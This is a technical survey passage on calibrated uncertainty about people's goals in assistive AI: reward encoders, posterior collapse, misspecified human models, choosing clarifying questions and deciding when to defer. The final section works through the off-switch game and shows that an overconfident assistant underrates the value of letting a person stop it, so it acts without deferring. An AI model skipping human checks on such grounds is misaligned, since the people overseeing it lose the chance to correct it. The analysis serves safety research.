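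Unlike a list of goals, z has no meaning fixed in advance. The decoder defines the exact posterior over z, and it changes throughout training. A network can therefore be close to that posterior even when the decoder describes people poorly.

Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on simulated users who disagreed about where a robot should put a bowl, or about whether a chatbot's answer should be helpful or honest. On answers where the two types of user disagreed, a single shared reward model based on the language model Llama 2 7B predicted 47% of choices correctly, and VPL predicted 76%. The weight on the KL term cycled between 0 and 1 in the robot experiments but was zero in the language experiments. With a weight of zero, nothing keeps the Gaussian from shrinking to a point, so its width has no Bayesian interpretation in the language experiments.

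A system can also use the encoder's distribution to choose which questions to ask. Poddar and colleagues sampled many small sets of comparisons, ran the encoder on every possible pattern of answers to each set, and kept the set whose answers would be most informative about z. In simulated control tasks, policies conditioned on these answers did as well as policies conditioned on answers to twice as many randomly chosen questions.

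This is a fairly weak test of the uncertainty. The method selects the questions once, after training, and gives every new user the same ones, so the encoder never has to estimate what is still unknown about a particular person. The calculation also treats all answers as equally likely. If only 5% of people would give one of two answers, the question can yield at most 0.20 nats of information on average, but under this assumption it could appear to yield up to 0.69. The method can therefore favour questions that are revealing only when someone gives a rare answer.

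### When the encoder ignores the user

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL often stops using z altogether. This failure, called posterior collapse, was already known in variational autoencoders. The decoder receives the full question and both candidate answers, which is enough to predict what most people prefer. Early in training, z is noisy and helps little, so the decoder can learn to ignore it. Then only the KL term still trains the encoder, and even with a tiny weight it pulls every user's distribution to the prior.

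Kim and Kim tested for collapse by reversing all of a user's choices, which should make a working encoder produce a very different estimate of the user. On a simple dataset about pets, the mean of z changed sign and the variance stayed the same in a run that had not collapsed. In a collapsed run, neither changed. Replacing the inferred z with a random sample from the prior also barely changed a collapsed model's predictions.

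They then measured "active units", the share of the numbers in z whose mean varies noticeably between users. On a dataset with four types of user, VPL had no active units with either of two Llama 3 models at any of the three KL weights they tried. With two types of user, it collapsed at one of the weights.

A collapsed posterior looks like a cautious estimate because it is as wide as the prior. It is also the exact posterior under the learned model, because when the decoder ignores z, every value of z explains the user's answers equally well and Bayes' rule returns the prior. The inference gap is therefore zero, and z would pass a rank test. The problem is the decoder, which no longer represents differences between people.

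Suppose 60% of visitors always prefer tea to coffee and the other 40% always prefer coffee. A collapsed model gives tea a probability of 0.60 for everyone, even someone who has just chosen coffee ten times in a row. Because no answer can change the model's estimate of z, an assistant that kept asking until its uncertainty about z fell would never stop, and one that calculated the expected information gain before asking would never ask. An assistant that measured its uncertainty by how much the predicted rewards varied with z would find no variation and register no uncertainty about the person.

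Kim and Kim's remedy, swap-guided preference learning (SPL), makes three changes. For each user, it creates an imaginary user with the opposite choices, and penalizes the encoder unless the two users' means point in opposite directions and their variances agree. It also replaces the Gaussian with a more flexible distribution, in which the information that reverses with the choices controls the shifts and the rest controls the scale. Finally, it uses z to rescale the decoder's internal features, so that z influences the reward more directly.

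| Four types of user | Correct predictions, 3B model | Active units, 3B model | Correct predictions, 8B model | Active units, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single shared reward | 57.1% | – | 57.4% | – |
| VPL | 57.0% | 0% | 57.1% | 0% |
| SPL | 61.6% | 82% | 62.2% | 96% |

The changes work mainly in combination. With the 8B model, the penalty alone left z collapsed, and the flexible distribution alone reached 59.1% with 11% of units active. Together they reached 62.1% with 94% of units active. Training required only slightly more resources.

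Avoiding collapse doesn't guarantee that z is useful. On the dataset with two types of user, VPL with the 3B model had 88% of its units active at one KL weight, but it predicted choices about as accurately as a single shared reward (62.4% against 62.3%). Active units show that the encoder's output varies, but it can vary for reasons unrelated to what the user wants.

Kim and Kim measured accuracy and active units but not calibration, and there are reasons to doubt the width of SPL's distributions. The KL weights were between 0.0000003 and 0.00003. With a fixed decoder and a handful of answers per user, even the largest weight would make the best distribution count each answer as if the user had given it thousands of times. The mirror-image penalty doesn't come from Bayes' rule either. In the pets dataset, every user prefers birds to rabbits, so each user's imaginary opposite prefers rabbits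 to birds, which nobody in the population does. The exact posterior for that imaginary user need not mirror the real user's.

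## What happens when the person is unlike the agents in training?

An inference network learns from simulated people, and real people differ from them. They may be more careless than the simulator assumes, get distracted, or want things that the prior treats as rare. The network may then reproduce a wrong model's exact posterior, or its estimate may differ from that posterior. In both cases, the assistant may be too sure of someone's goal, but a better network helps only in the second case.

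### An exact answer from a wrong model

Suppose a person has one of two equally likely goals, A or B, and chooses between two actions at each step. One action is worth 0.5 more than the other to someone with goal A, and 0.5 less to someone with goal B. Under the Boltzmann formula, each step that favours A multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.5β), so after two such steps

P(A | two steps) = exp(β) ÷ (exp(β) + 1)

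| Steps, all favouring A | Exact posterior for A, β = 1 | Exact posterior for A, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.998 |

Suppose the designer trained the network on simulated people with a β of 3, and the training worked perfectly. After two steps the network outputs 0.95, which is the exact posterior for that model. The amortization gap is zero, and the network would pass any calibration test on simulated people. But if real people have a β of 1, only 73% of those who take these two steps want A. A larger network, more training or a slow exact sampler would all still give 0.95.

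*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) measures the effect of a related error, a wrong assumption about how reliably people choose what kind of feedback to give. Its measure is the KL divergence between the beliefs under the right and wrong parameters. By that measure, the network is off by 0.27 nats, almost as much as the kitchen network, whose error of 0.314 nats came entirely from the amortization gap.

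Observing the person for longer doesn't quickly solve the problem, because the network treats each step as if the person had taken it three times. After ten steps, it would assign at least 95% probability to one goal for 82% of these people, and that goal would be wrong for about 16% of that group.

Small errors in β matter much less. With β at 1.2, the network would output 0.77 instead of 0.73. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) tested several simulated biases and likewise found that small errors in the model of the person didn't lead to large errors in the inferred rewards, as long as the model was likely to meet certain conditions.

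A designer can also estimate β for each person. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) estimated it accurately for simulated people who followed the Boltzmann formula. When the default β was too low, the inferred rewards were less accurate than with a fitted β, but the resulting behaviour was about as good. A designer could also train an amortized version on people with different values of β. If half of them had a β of 1 and half a β of 3, the exact posterior after the two steps would be 0.86.

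### Departures from the exact posterior

One can measure the other kind of error by giving the network and a slow sampler the same unfamiliar behaviour and the same wrong model. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* did this for the drift-diffusion model, which treats a choice between two options as a random walk that ends when it reaches a threshold. The network inferred five parameters, including the thresholds, from simulated response times. In some datasets, 10% of the responses were fast guesses, slow responses caused by mind-wandering, or a mix of the two, and the training data had contained neither kind.

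| Contamination | Median distance between the network's posterior and the sampler's |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25 |
| Slow responses | 0.55 |
| Fast and slow | 1.90 |
| Fast guesses | 2.66 |

The sampler used the same wrong model, so the increase is entirely inference gap. Fast guesses probably contribute the most to it because the drift-diffusion model allows an occasional slow response but makes a very fast one almost impossible. The distance doesn't show whether the network's posterior was too narrow or too wide. According to *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (2026), extrapolating to unfamiliar data often produces overconfident or misleading posteriors.

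An unfamiliar prior can have the same effect. Elsemüller, Pratz and colleagues (2025), in *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?*, trained networks to estimate two averages from 100 noisy observations, then tested them on averages drawn from a different prior. The networks did poorly compared with exact inference, which still works well here because, with 100 observations, it gives the data 99% of the weight and the prior only 1%.

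Departing from the exact posterior can also help. When the data were noisier than the model assumed, the networks were less affected than exact inference. When outliers replaced some of the observations, the most accurate and best calibrated networks were those that had also trained on unlabelled data with outliers and learned to summarize it like simulated data, and they did much better than the exact posterior.

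That extra training made the results worse when the prior differed from the training prior. If someone has an unusual goal, making their behaviour look like that of simulated people removes the evidence that they are unusual. In a second task, restoring blurred digits, the extra training reduced the error from 0.33 to as little as 0.17 when two rows of every image were black. When the digits came from a different collection, it raised the error from 0.25 to between 0.31 and 0.39.

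Outliers are still a problem when the network learns the likelihood instead of the posterior. *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference* (2026) proves that they can distort the resulting posterior without bound.

### Coverage under changed noise

The results of Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026), in *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, look more reassuring. Each of their tasks was a linear regression with 20 unknown coefficients, which came from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 9. They compared Deep Sets, a network that adds up a code for each observation, with a Set Transformer, which also compares the observations with one another. They tested both on 600 new tasks for each type of noise:

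| Noise | Deep Sets: squared error | Deep Sets: coverage of 95% intervals | Set Transformer: squared error | Set Transformer: coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, standard deviation 1 | 6.86 | 98.0% | 1.72 | 98.4% |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 3 | 7.17 | 97.4% | 1.56 | 99.1% |
| Skewed (four versions) | 6.78–8.00 | 97.2–97.7% | 1.54–1.73 | 98.6–98.9% |
| Two unequal peaks (worst case) | 9.99 | 95.3% | 3.36 | 95.5% |

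Coverage never fell below 95%, but the test was mild. Tripling the noise reduced the signal-to-noise ratio from about 1,620 to 180, so the larger noise made up only 0.6% of the variation in the data. Tripling it should still have multiplied the squared error of exact inference by about nine. The networks' errors hardly changed, which suggests that most of the error came from the networks themselves. Shreshtth and colleagues also don't say clearly which noise the networks trained on, so some of these rows may not involve a shift.

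In another of their experiments, coverage fell sharply without any shift. Each task's 20 coefficients were drawn together, as one set from a fixed list. With five sets on the list, the 95% intervals of Deep Sets and the Set Transformer contained the true values 98.0% and 99.9% of the time. With 50 sets, coverage fell to 31.5% and 62.3%. Exact inference would almost always identify the right set from the ten or more observations in each task, so nearly all of this error is inference gap.

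The comparison with goal inference is loose because these networks learned to output a single best estimate rather than a posterior. It still shows why a designer should check coverage on simulated people before attributing poor coverage on real people to the model of behaviour.

### Detecting unfamiliar behaviour

Running a slow sampler on recorded behaviour shows whether the network has departed from the exact posterior, but an assistant needs a warning within seconds. The usual method uses the network's summary of its observations, which is a short list of numbers. Kühmichel and colleagues explain that one can apply any outlier score to this summary to see how typical a real person is of the simulated agents.

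In *Detecting Model Misspecification*, an extra training term gives the summaries of simulated people a standard bell-curve distribution, which makes outliers easier to spot. The designer then measures the distance between real and simulated summaries and flags any distance larger than 95% of those in simulated cases. With three wrong models of an epidemic, this test flagged between 63% and nearly 100% of single time series, and practically all groups of five. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) uses a similar distance to decide when to correct the network's input.

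Such an alarm can miss a wrong model because the summary keeps only the information useful for inference under that model. When a network estimated two averages from a two-number summary, the distance revealed a changed prior but not a changed noise level. With four numbers it revealed both, but the network's posterior also moved further from the exact one when the noise changed.

The distance is also a poor guide to how wrong the posterior is. One network learned to infer handwriting style from images of the digits 0 to 4, written in a narrow range of styles. When it also received the digit's label, extreme styles gave a distance of 0.17 and an error of 0.90. The unfamiliar digit 9 gave a distance of 2.47, about 15 times as large, but a smaller error of 0.69.

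In the two-goal example, two steps towards A are ordinary for a simulated person with a β of 3, so no alarm would go off. Even ten steps give only weak evidence. An alarm that goes off when the steps split 6–4 or more evenly would catch 52% of people with a β of 1, but it would also go off for 9% of people who fit the model.

One can also compare the network's predictions with what the person does next. After two steps towards A, the model with β at 3 predicts that 79% of people will take the next step towards A too, while the model with β at 1 predicts 56%. A single step isn't enough to tell which β fits better, but the next steps of 50 people usually would be. Such checks can reveal a bad model of people in general well before they reveal that a particular person is unusual.

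Predictive checks are indirect because the predictions depend on a posterior that may be wrong. In Elsemüller and colleagues' test with two averages, a predictive check reliably exposed the failures under a changed prior but barely responded to changed noise or outliers. It followed the error closely in the test with blurred digits. Tests on simulated data can miss the problem altogether. One of their networks did well on simulated data but failed badly on the noisier data.

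Some people are unlike the simulated ones but behave in ways that look normal. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a grid with one reward at the top and another at the bottom. A person who plans at most four steps ahead walks to the bottom reward without considering the top one. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the bottom reward can't be worth much less to that person than the top one. A simulated person who liked the bottom reward would take the same path, so the summary looks typical and the person's next steps match the predictions.

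Similarly, someone who takes biscuits from a shelf by the door because they don't think far enough ahead to consider the soup looks just like someone who prefers biscuits. An observer could tell the two apart by watching them in a kitchen where the soup is closer. *Human irrationality* found that, in random environments and a simulated driving task, wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed reward inference far more than irrationality did when the observer knew about it.

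### Calibration on real people

Few studies measure calibration on real human behaviour, and no published study seems to measure it for a theory-of-mind network's posterior over people's goals or a reward encoder's posterior over their rewards. The closest studies predict what people will do next, which researchers can check without knowing the people's goals.

*IntentTwin* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a fine-tuned language model to predict the next actions of online shoppers. When the model chose from 16 options that included the true action, it was right 75% of the time and its calibration error was 0.064. But in a third of the cases, the true action was the only option that had never occurred in training, which could give it away. Without this clue, the calibration error was 0.076. When the system generated the options itself, accuracy fell to 52% and the calibration error rose to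 0.098. The same shoppers could appear in both the training and test data, so these figures don't show how well calibrated the system would be for a new person.

Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti (2026), in *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty*, predicted whether drivers on real motorways would change lanes within four seconds. They applied Bayes' rule repeatedly, using two simple statistical models of driving instead of an amortized network. Adjusting the probabilities to match observed frequencies reduced the models' calibration errors from 0.093 and 0.056 to 0.036 and 0.022. Before the adjustment, when the more accurate model put the probability of a lane change between 0.2 and 0.4, drivers changed lanes much more often than it predicted. This underestimate is not visible in the low average error, and it occurred in a range where a cautious system might well hesitate.

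In *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation*, Du, Bowman and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model that takes video and text, to list the ten most likely next actions in clips from two sets of first-person kitchen videos. They ran it five times on each clip and tried three ways of combining the lists. The method whose combined list most often contained the true action also had the highest calibration error for its top choice. A single run had the lowest calibration error on both sets of videos.

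## Is the uncertainty good enough to choose what to ask?

An assistant that is unsure what someone wants can ask. One answer can settle what minutes of watching would not, but each question interrupts the person. To decide whether a question is worth the interruption, the assistant uses its posterior to estimate how useful the answer would be. If the posterior is overconfident, the assistant underestimates how useful answers are.

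### Two ways to value a question

Expected information gain measures how much an answer should reduce uncertainty:

EIG(question) = H(goal) − average over answers of H(goal | answer)

H is the entropy of the assistant's posterior. The posterior also determines how likely each answer is, and so how much each one counts in the average. Swapping the roles of goal and answer gives the same number:

EIG(question) = H(answer) − average over goals of H(answer | goal)

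This version is often easier to compute, because a question may have only two possible answers while a reward function has many unknown parts.

The value of information measures how much better the assistant's decision should turn out:

VOI(question) = average over answers of (best expected outcome after the answer) − best expected outcome now

The assistant should ask a question when the value of information outweighs the burden of asking. That value depends on three quantities, each calculated from the posterior: the value of acting now, the probability of each answer, and the value of acting after each answer.

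In the kitchen, let the right help be worth 1 and the wrong help −1. These are the values of four questions after the walk to the cupboard, assuming that the person answers truthfully:

| Question | EIG, exact posterior (nats) | EIG, network (nats) | VOI, exact posterior | VOI, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea, coffee or soup? | 0.898 | 0.375 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Is it tea? | 0.673 | 0.325 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
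| Is it coffee? | 0.611 | 0.279 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| Is it soup? | 0.325 | 0.098 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The two measures can disagree. Asking about tea is more informative than asking about coffee, but the two questions are worth the same, because after either answer the assistant chooses wrongly only if the person wants soup. A question can also be very informative and worth nothing. If the person is equally likely to prefer any of four radio stations, asking which station they prefer yields 1.39 nats, but the answer doesn't help the assistant choose a drink.

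### What a wrong posterior costs

Suppose asking a question reduces the reward by 0.3. Asking the first question and then helping correctly is worth 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Making tea at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 under the exact posterior, so the assistant should ask. But making tea is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 under the network's posterior, so the assistant makes tea without asking. It gets 0.2 on average instead of 0.7, an average loss of 0.5 each time someone makes this walk.

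The break-even point is a probability of 0.85 for the top goal. A network that gave (0.84, 0.12, 0.04) would still be overconfident, with an inference gap of 0.136 nats, but its assistant would ask and lose nothing. Errors close to the break-even point also do little harm, because asking and acting are then worth nearly the same. The size of the inference gap is therefore only a rough guide to how much the assistant loses.

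An underconfident posterior leads to needless questions. Suppose the person is holding the tea tin, and the exact posterior gives tea 0.95. Making tea is then worth 0.9. If the network gives tea only 0.70, the estimated value falls to 0.4, so the assistant asks and gets 0.7, which is 0.2 less than making tea. A needless question loses at most 0.3 here, while failing to ask can lose up to 1.7 if the network puts all its probability on the wrong goal. But needless questions may be far more common. If nine out of ten people make their goal obvious, an assistant that always asks loses 0.3 on each of the nine, or 2.7 in total, while one that never asks loses 0.5 on the tenth.

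Average calibration doesn't prevent these losses. The network described earlier gives tea a probability of 0.80 for every walk, when it should be 0.60 for half of the walks and 1.00 for the rest. Acting therefore always has an expected value of 0.6 under the network's posterior, so the assistant always asks and gets 0.70. With the exact posterior, it would ask only in the ambiguous half and act in the other half, averaging 0.85.

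In the table, the network puts the questions in the same order as the exact posterior, so its overconfidence affects whether the assistant asks a question but not which one it chooses. Other errors do change the order. In the earlier example with two correlated rewards, the assistant knew the difference between someone's rewards for tea and coffee better than their average. Suppose it can ask about either one, and the answer has a noise variance of 0.1. Under the exact posterior, asking about the average yields 1.18 nats and asking about the difference yields 0.55. Under the best approximation with independent Gaussians, the figures are 0.33 and 0.78, so the assistant would ask about the difference.

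### Asking or acting with REVOIR

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply this comparison to requests in ordinary language, where nobody can list all the possible goals. Their method, REVOIR, has a language model propose a few hypotheses about what the user means, five in their question-answering tests. The model scores how well each hypothesis fits the conversation, and the scores, rescaled to add up to one, serve as the posterior. REVOIR then proceeds as follows:

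1. It proposes an action and estimates its reward under each hypothesis. The weighted average, minus costs, is the value of acting.
2. It proposes several questions and simulates the user's answer to each one under each hypothesis.
3. It updates the weights after each simulated answer and estimates how good the next action would be. The weighted average, minus the cost to the user of reading and answering, is the value of asking.
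4. It asks the best question if asking has the higher value, and acts otherwise.

REVOIR can also allow for corrections after a wrong action. Suppose the person in the kitchen can reject the tea and get the right thing instead, but the waste and delay reduce the value of the outcome by 0.5. REVOIR estimates the probability of a correction as one minus the largest weight, which is 0.40 for the exact posterior and 0.10 for the network's. Making tea is then worth 1 − 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.80 by the exact posterior and 1 − 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.95 by the network's. Both exceed 0.7, so acting is right and the network's error does no harm.

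One test used ADAPT, a simulated household where an assistant prepares meals for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given example preferences from a set of users, REVOIR satisfied 59% of preferences for users in that set and 56% for new users. A policy fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Without examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as an assistant that always asked, while asking one-eleventh as many questions.

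Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also compared REVOIR's value-of-information rule with two alternatives on ambiguous factual questions. One used expected information gain instead, and the other kept asking until the entropy of the weights fell below a threshold. With GPT-5.4-mini, both alternatives were about as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. With the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the best scores were 0.55 for REVOIR, 0.54 for information gain and 0.52 for the entropy threshold, compared with 0.49 for answering at once. When users could correct wrong answers, REVOIR scored 0.57 on Llama and needed 3.6 questions and corrections per conversation, while the information-gain rule scored 0.58 and needed 6.9.

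More reasoning didn't make models better at deciding when to ask. Without REVOIR, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions once its reasoning effort was set above "low", and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found similar trends in other small models and suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to compose the answer. The strongest models of late 2026 may behave differently.

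All the users were simulated. In the question-answering tests, GPT-4o-mini played the user, and human annotators agreed with its decisions to accept or reject an answer in 72 of 89 cases. REVOIR used a different model to predict the user's answers, so its predictions could be wrong, as they would be with real people.

These experiments compare rules for using a posterior, not the quality of different posteriors. REVOIR and the two methods closest to it computed their posteriors in the same way, and the scores measure the number of questions and correct answers, not how often a hypothesis with a weight of 0.6 was true. There is also a theoretical reason to care about the weights. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that free information can't worsen the expected outcome for an assistant that picks the best of a fixed set of actions. The proof requires the possible later posteriors to average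 out to the current one, and language models only partly meet that condition.

### Doubt about the person and doubt about the world

An assistant may know that someone wants tea but not which cupboard holds the tin. Asking would work, but looking would spare the person the question. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, separate these two kinds of doubt in assistants that use software tools. Their method, PROUR, has a language model propose several interpretations of the user's goal independently of one another, and estimates the probabilities of the next action under each. The entropy of the next action then splits into two parts:

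H(average prediction) = [H(average prediction) − average H(prediction given a goal)] + average H(prediction given a goal)

The part in brackets is large when different goals call for different actions, and only the user can resolve that. The last term is the uncertainty that would remain if the goal were known. If the part in brackets exceeds 0.25, PROUR asks the user. If only the last term exceeds its threshold of 0.20, PROUR looks things up. Otherwise, it acts.

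The assistant uses sampled interpretations in place of the posterior, so overconfidence can keep it from noticing that it should ask a question. Suppose each kitchen goal calls for a different action and the assistant draws five interpretations. If all five agree, the assistant detects no uncertainty about the person's goal. This happens 8% of the time with the exact posterior and 59% of the time with the network's posterior.

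On simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, PROUR completed 28.17% of tasks, compared with 23.60% for the best earlier method and 17.40% for the same model without PROUR. A version that could only ask the user completed 25.15%, and one that could only look things up completed 22.85%. In 19,022 steps that Li, Zhang and colleagues classified, 89% of the gaps in information were about the world, which called for looking things up, and 11% were about the user, which called for asking.

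Prompting a model to rate both kinds of doubt numerically takes less computation. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, prompts a model for its confidence in its next action and, separately, its uncertainty about the request. The assistant asks for clarification if that uncertainty is high enough. Matsnev tested this on household tasks, half of which left out necessary details, and measured the F1 score, which rewards asking when a detail is missing and not asking otherwise. Averaged over five models, the score was 73% higher than with a single confidence number. The second number therefore helps identify incomplete requests, but it can do so without matching how often requests with that number are actually incomplete.

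### Do better-calibrated reward models ask better questions?

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) directly compares posteriors of different quality. Its method, PreferenceEKF, learns a reward network from one person's comparisons between stretches of behaviour. It chooses each question based on the earlier answers, whereas VPL gives every new user the same questions.

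A full Gaussian over the network's weights would be too large to update, so PreferenceEKF restricts the weights to combinations of 200 directions. It finds these directions by training briefly on eight labelled comparisons and recording how the weights move. It then keeps a Gaussian over the 200 coordinates, including their correlations, and updates it after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, which treats a curved relationship as locally straight. To choose a question, it draws 100 reward networks from the Gaussian and looks for the comparison with the highest expected information gain. This is a comparison for which the sampled networks each make a fairly confident prediction, but their predictions conflict.

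Zhou and Biyik tested it on 12 simulated control tasks with 60 questions each. The answers came from a program that followed the Boltzmann formula, so some were mistaken. The alternatives were an ensemble of five separately trained networks, dropout (which switches off random parts of one network to get varied predictions), a Laplace approximation (a Gaussian fitted around the trained weights) and MCMC sampling of the last layer's weights. The score is the average log-likelihood of held-out choices over the course of learning:

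| Method | Gain from choosing questions instead of asking at random | PreferenceEKF's lead when both choose |
|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 (p = 0.077) | – |
| Ensemble | 0.12 (p < 0.001) | 0.05 |
| Dropout | −0.02 (p = 0.825) | 0.25 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 (p = 0.011) | 0.21 |
| Last-layer MCMC | 0.03 (p < 0.001) | 0.01 |

PreferenceEKF clearly beat all the alternatives except MCMC, which was about as good but took 780 minutes, while PreferenceEKF took 12. PreferenceEKF also had the lowest calibration error for predicted choices and the second-lowest Brier score, behind the ensemble. The published calibration scores cover only one task, with three runs per method, but PreferenceEKF and MCMC also did better than the other methods in reliability diagrams pooled over all the tasks.

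Better calibration doesn't seem to have improved PreferenceEKF's results by helping it choose better questions. PreferenceEKF gained almost nothing from choosing its questions, while the ensemble gained the most. Even with random questions, PreferenceEKF was about 0.04 ahead of the ensemble with chosen ones. Its advantage must come mainly from what it learns from each answer and from its better start, since it often predicted choices much better than the others before the first question. It may also have gained less from choosing questions because it had less room to improve. The comparison didn't train each method on the questions the others chose, which would separate these effects.

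In the one test with real people, Zhou and Biyik used labels from crowd workers, and choosing questions was no better than asking at random for any of the five methods. They suspect that the workers disagreed with one another, which a model of a single person can't represent.

### A language model that learns to ask

Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate a Bayesian program that asks questions, and checked the model's questions and beliefs against a reference posterior. In their film task, a simulated user has eight hidden weights, each representing how much they like one attribute of a film, such as comedy. The assistant asks ten questions of the form "do you prefer film A or film B?" and then recommends one of 40 other films. The Bayesian program keeps an independent Gaussian for each (transformed) weight, updates the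 Gaussians after each answer by maximizing the ELBO, and asks the question with the highest expected information gain.

The untrained model recommended the user's favourite film 3% of the time. After training on the teacher's questions and recommendations alone, it reached 8.5%. Given the same questions and answers, the reference posterior found the favourite 30.5% of the time, so the model had learned to ask informative questions but couldn't make good use of the answers. When it also learned to write down the teacher's estimates of the eight weights before each question, it reached 34.5%, compared with the teacher's 41%.

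The written estimates were close to the reference posterior's averages, but the questions remained poor. About 30% of them repeated an earlier question, and on average a question yielded 0.162 nats less information than the best one available. This may be partly due to the format, because the model writes one number per weight without any measure of uncertainty, and information gain depends on that uncertainty.

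On a second task, working out hidden logic circuits from yes-or-no tests, the model gave a probability for each of 24 unknown values. These probabilities were within 0.005 of the exact ones on average, and 97% of its questions were the most informative available. This is good evidence that a network can learn to form accurate beliefs and choose good questions together when the possibilities are finite. However, training a model on two of the study's three tasks did not make it better at the third, and when the third was the circuit task, the training made its questions worse.

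### The same rule with two posteriors

The comparison that comes closest to isolating the effect of posterior quality involves the teachers, not the language model. Li, Chang and Garcia reran the film task, replacing the independent Gaussians with 200,000 weighted samples, or "particles", which can represent correlations between the weights. They kept the same rule for choosing questions.

Different posteriors also lead to different recommendations from the same answers, so a better result need not mean better questions. To remove this effect, Li, Chang and Garcia also had the particle posterior make the final recommendation for every teacher:

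| Posterior and question rule | Information lost per question (nats) | Favourite found, own recommendation | Favourite found, common recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussians, random questions | 0.203 | 37.3% | 41.3% |
| Gaussians, closest to even odds | 0.122 | 42.8% | 48.5% |
| Gaussians, information gain | 0.055 | 41.0% | 47.3% |
| Particles, information gain | 0.001 | 56.2% | 57.1% |

The percentages were measured on 1,000 test users, and the information lost was measured on the simulated users that supplied the training data. With the same rule for both, the same recommender found the favourite 57.1% of the time when the questions were chosen using the particle posterior and 47.3% when they were chosen using the Gaussians. Better questions therefore account for about 10 of the 15 percentage points of difference between the two teachers' own results.

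The particle posterior's low information loss is unsurprising, because it is measured against that same posterior. The success rates are more independent evidence, since they depend on the user's true favourite. But the two teachers also computed information gain differently. The Gaussian teacher estimated it from only 64 samples, so some of its bad choices may come from sampling noise rather than from the shape of its posterior.

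More informative questions don't always lead to better decisions. The rule in the second row ignores the width of the posterior and picks the pair of films whose predicted answer is closest to even odds. Its questions lost more than twice as much information as those chosen for information gain, but its recommendations were at least as good (the difference of 1.8 points could be chance). Information gain counts what is learned about all eight weights, including those that don't affect which film comes first.

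The Gaussian teacher's error is mostly an approximation gap, because it fits its posterior to each user separately and its independent Gaussians can't represent correlations. No experiment described here replaces an exact posterior with an amortized one while keeping the question rule and the final decision the same. The film task shows that a poor posterior can lead an assistant to ask the wrong questions. But it fixes the number of questions at ten, so it can't measure the kitchen network's error of stopping too soon.

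## Is it good enough to decide when to defer?

Deference means leaving a decision to the person. One way an assistant can defer is to announce what it is about to do and give the person a chance to stop it, instead of asking what they want. Whether this is worth the wait depends on the assistant's posterior, and an overconfident posterior leads the assistant to underestimate how useful the person's judgment is.

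### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces this choice to a simple game. The assistant has a plan whose value to the person, U, may be positive or negative. The person knows U, but the assistant has only a probability distribution over it. The assistant can act at once, which yields U, or stop, which yields 0. It can also defer by showing the person the plan and letting them allow it or switch the assistant off. The assistant aims only to maximize the value to the person.

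A rational person allows the plan if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so deferring yields U or 0, whichever is larger. Without the person's help, the assistant can only choose the option that is better on average. Writing E for an average under the assistant's posterior,

gain from deferring = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The gain is the value of the information that the person's decision provides. It can't be negative, because max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, so its average is never less than E[U] or 0. If acting looks better than stopping, the gain simplifies to E[max(−U, 0)], the average harm that the person would prevent. An assistant that is certain the plan is good expects no harm, so its gain is zero.

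The argument works only if the person's decision depends on U. If the person pressed the switch at random, deferring would yield a fixed fraction of E[U], which is never more than the value of the better option, acting or stopping.

In the kitchen, with the right help again worth 1 and the wrong help −1, the options have these expected values after the walk to the cupboard:

| | Exact posterior (tea 0.60) | Network (tea 0.90) |
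|---|---|---|
| Make tea at once | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a person who is always right | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Gain from deferring | 0.40 | 0.10 |

If deferring carries no penalty, the assistant defers with either posterior, and the network's overconfidence does no harm. Now suppose that the interruption lowers the payoff by 0.2. With the exact posterior, deferring is still worth 0.40, more than making tea, so the assistant defers. With the network's posterior, deferring appears to be worth 0.70 and making tea 0.80, so the assistant makes tea. Making tea actually yields 0.20 on average, which is 0.20 less than deferring.

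The gain can shrink much faster when U is continuous. If the exact posterior for U is a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, deferring gains 0.083. If a network gets the mean right but halves the standard deviation, the gain computed from its posterior is 0.004, about a twentieth as much.

### When the person can be wrong

Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether or not they want tea. If the assistant gives tea a probability of p, then

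value of deferring = p × (1 − e) − (1 − p) × e = p − e

value of making tea = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

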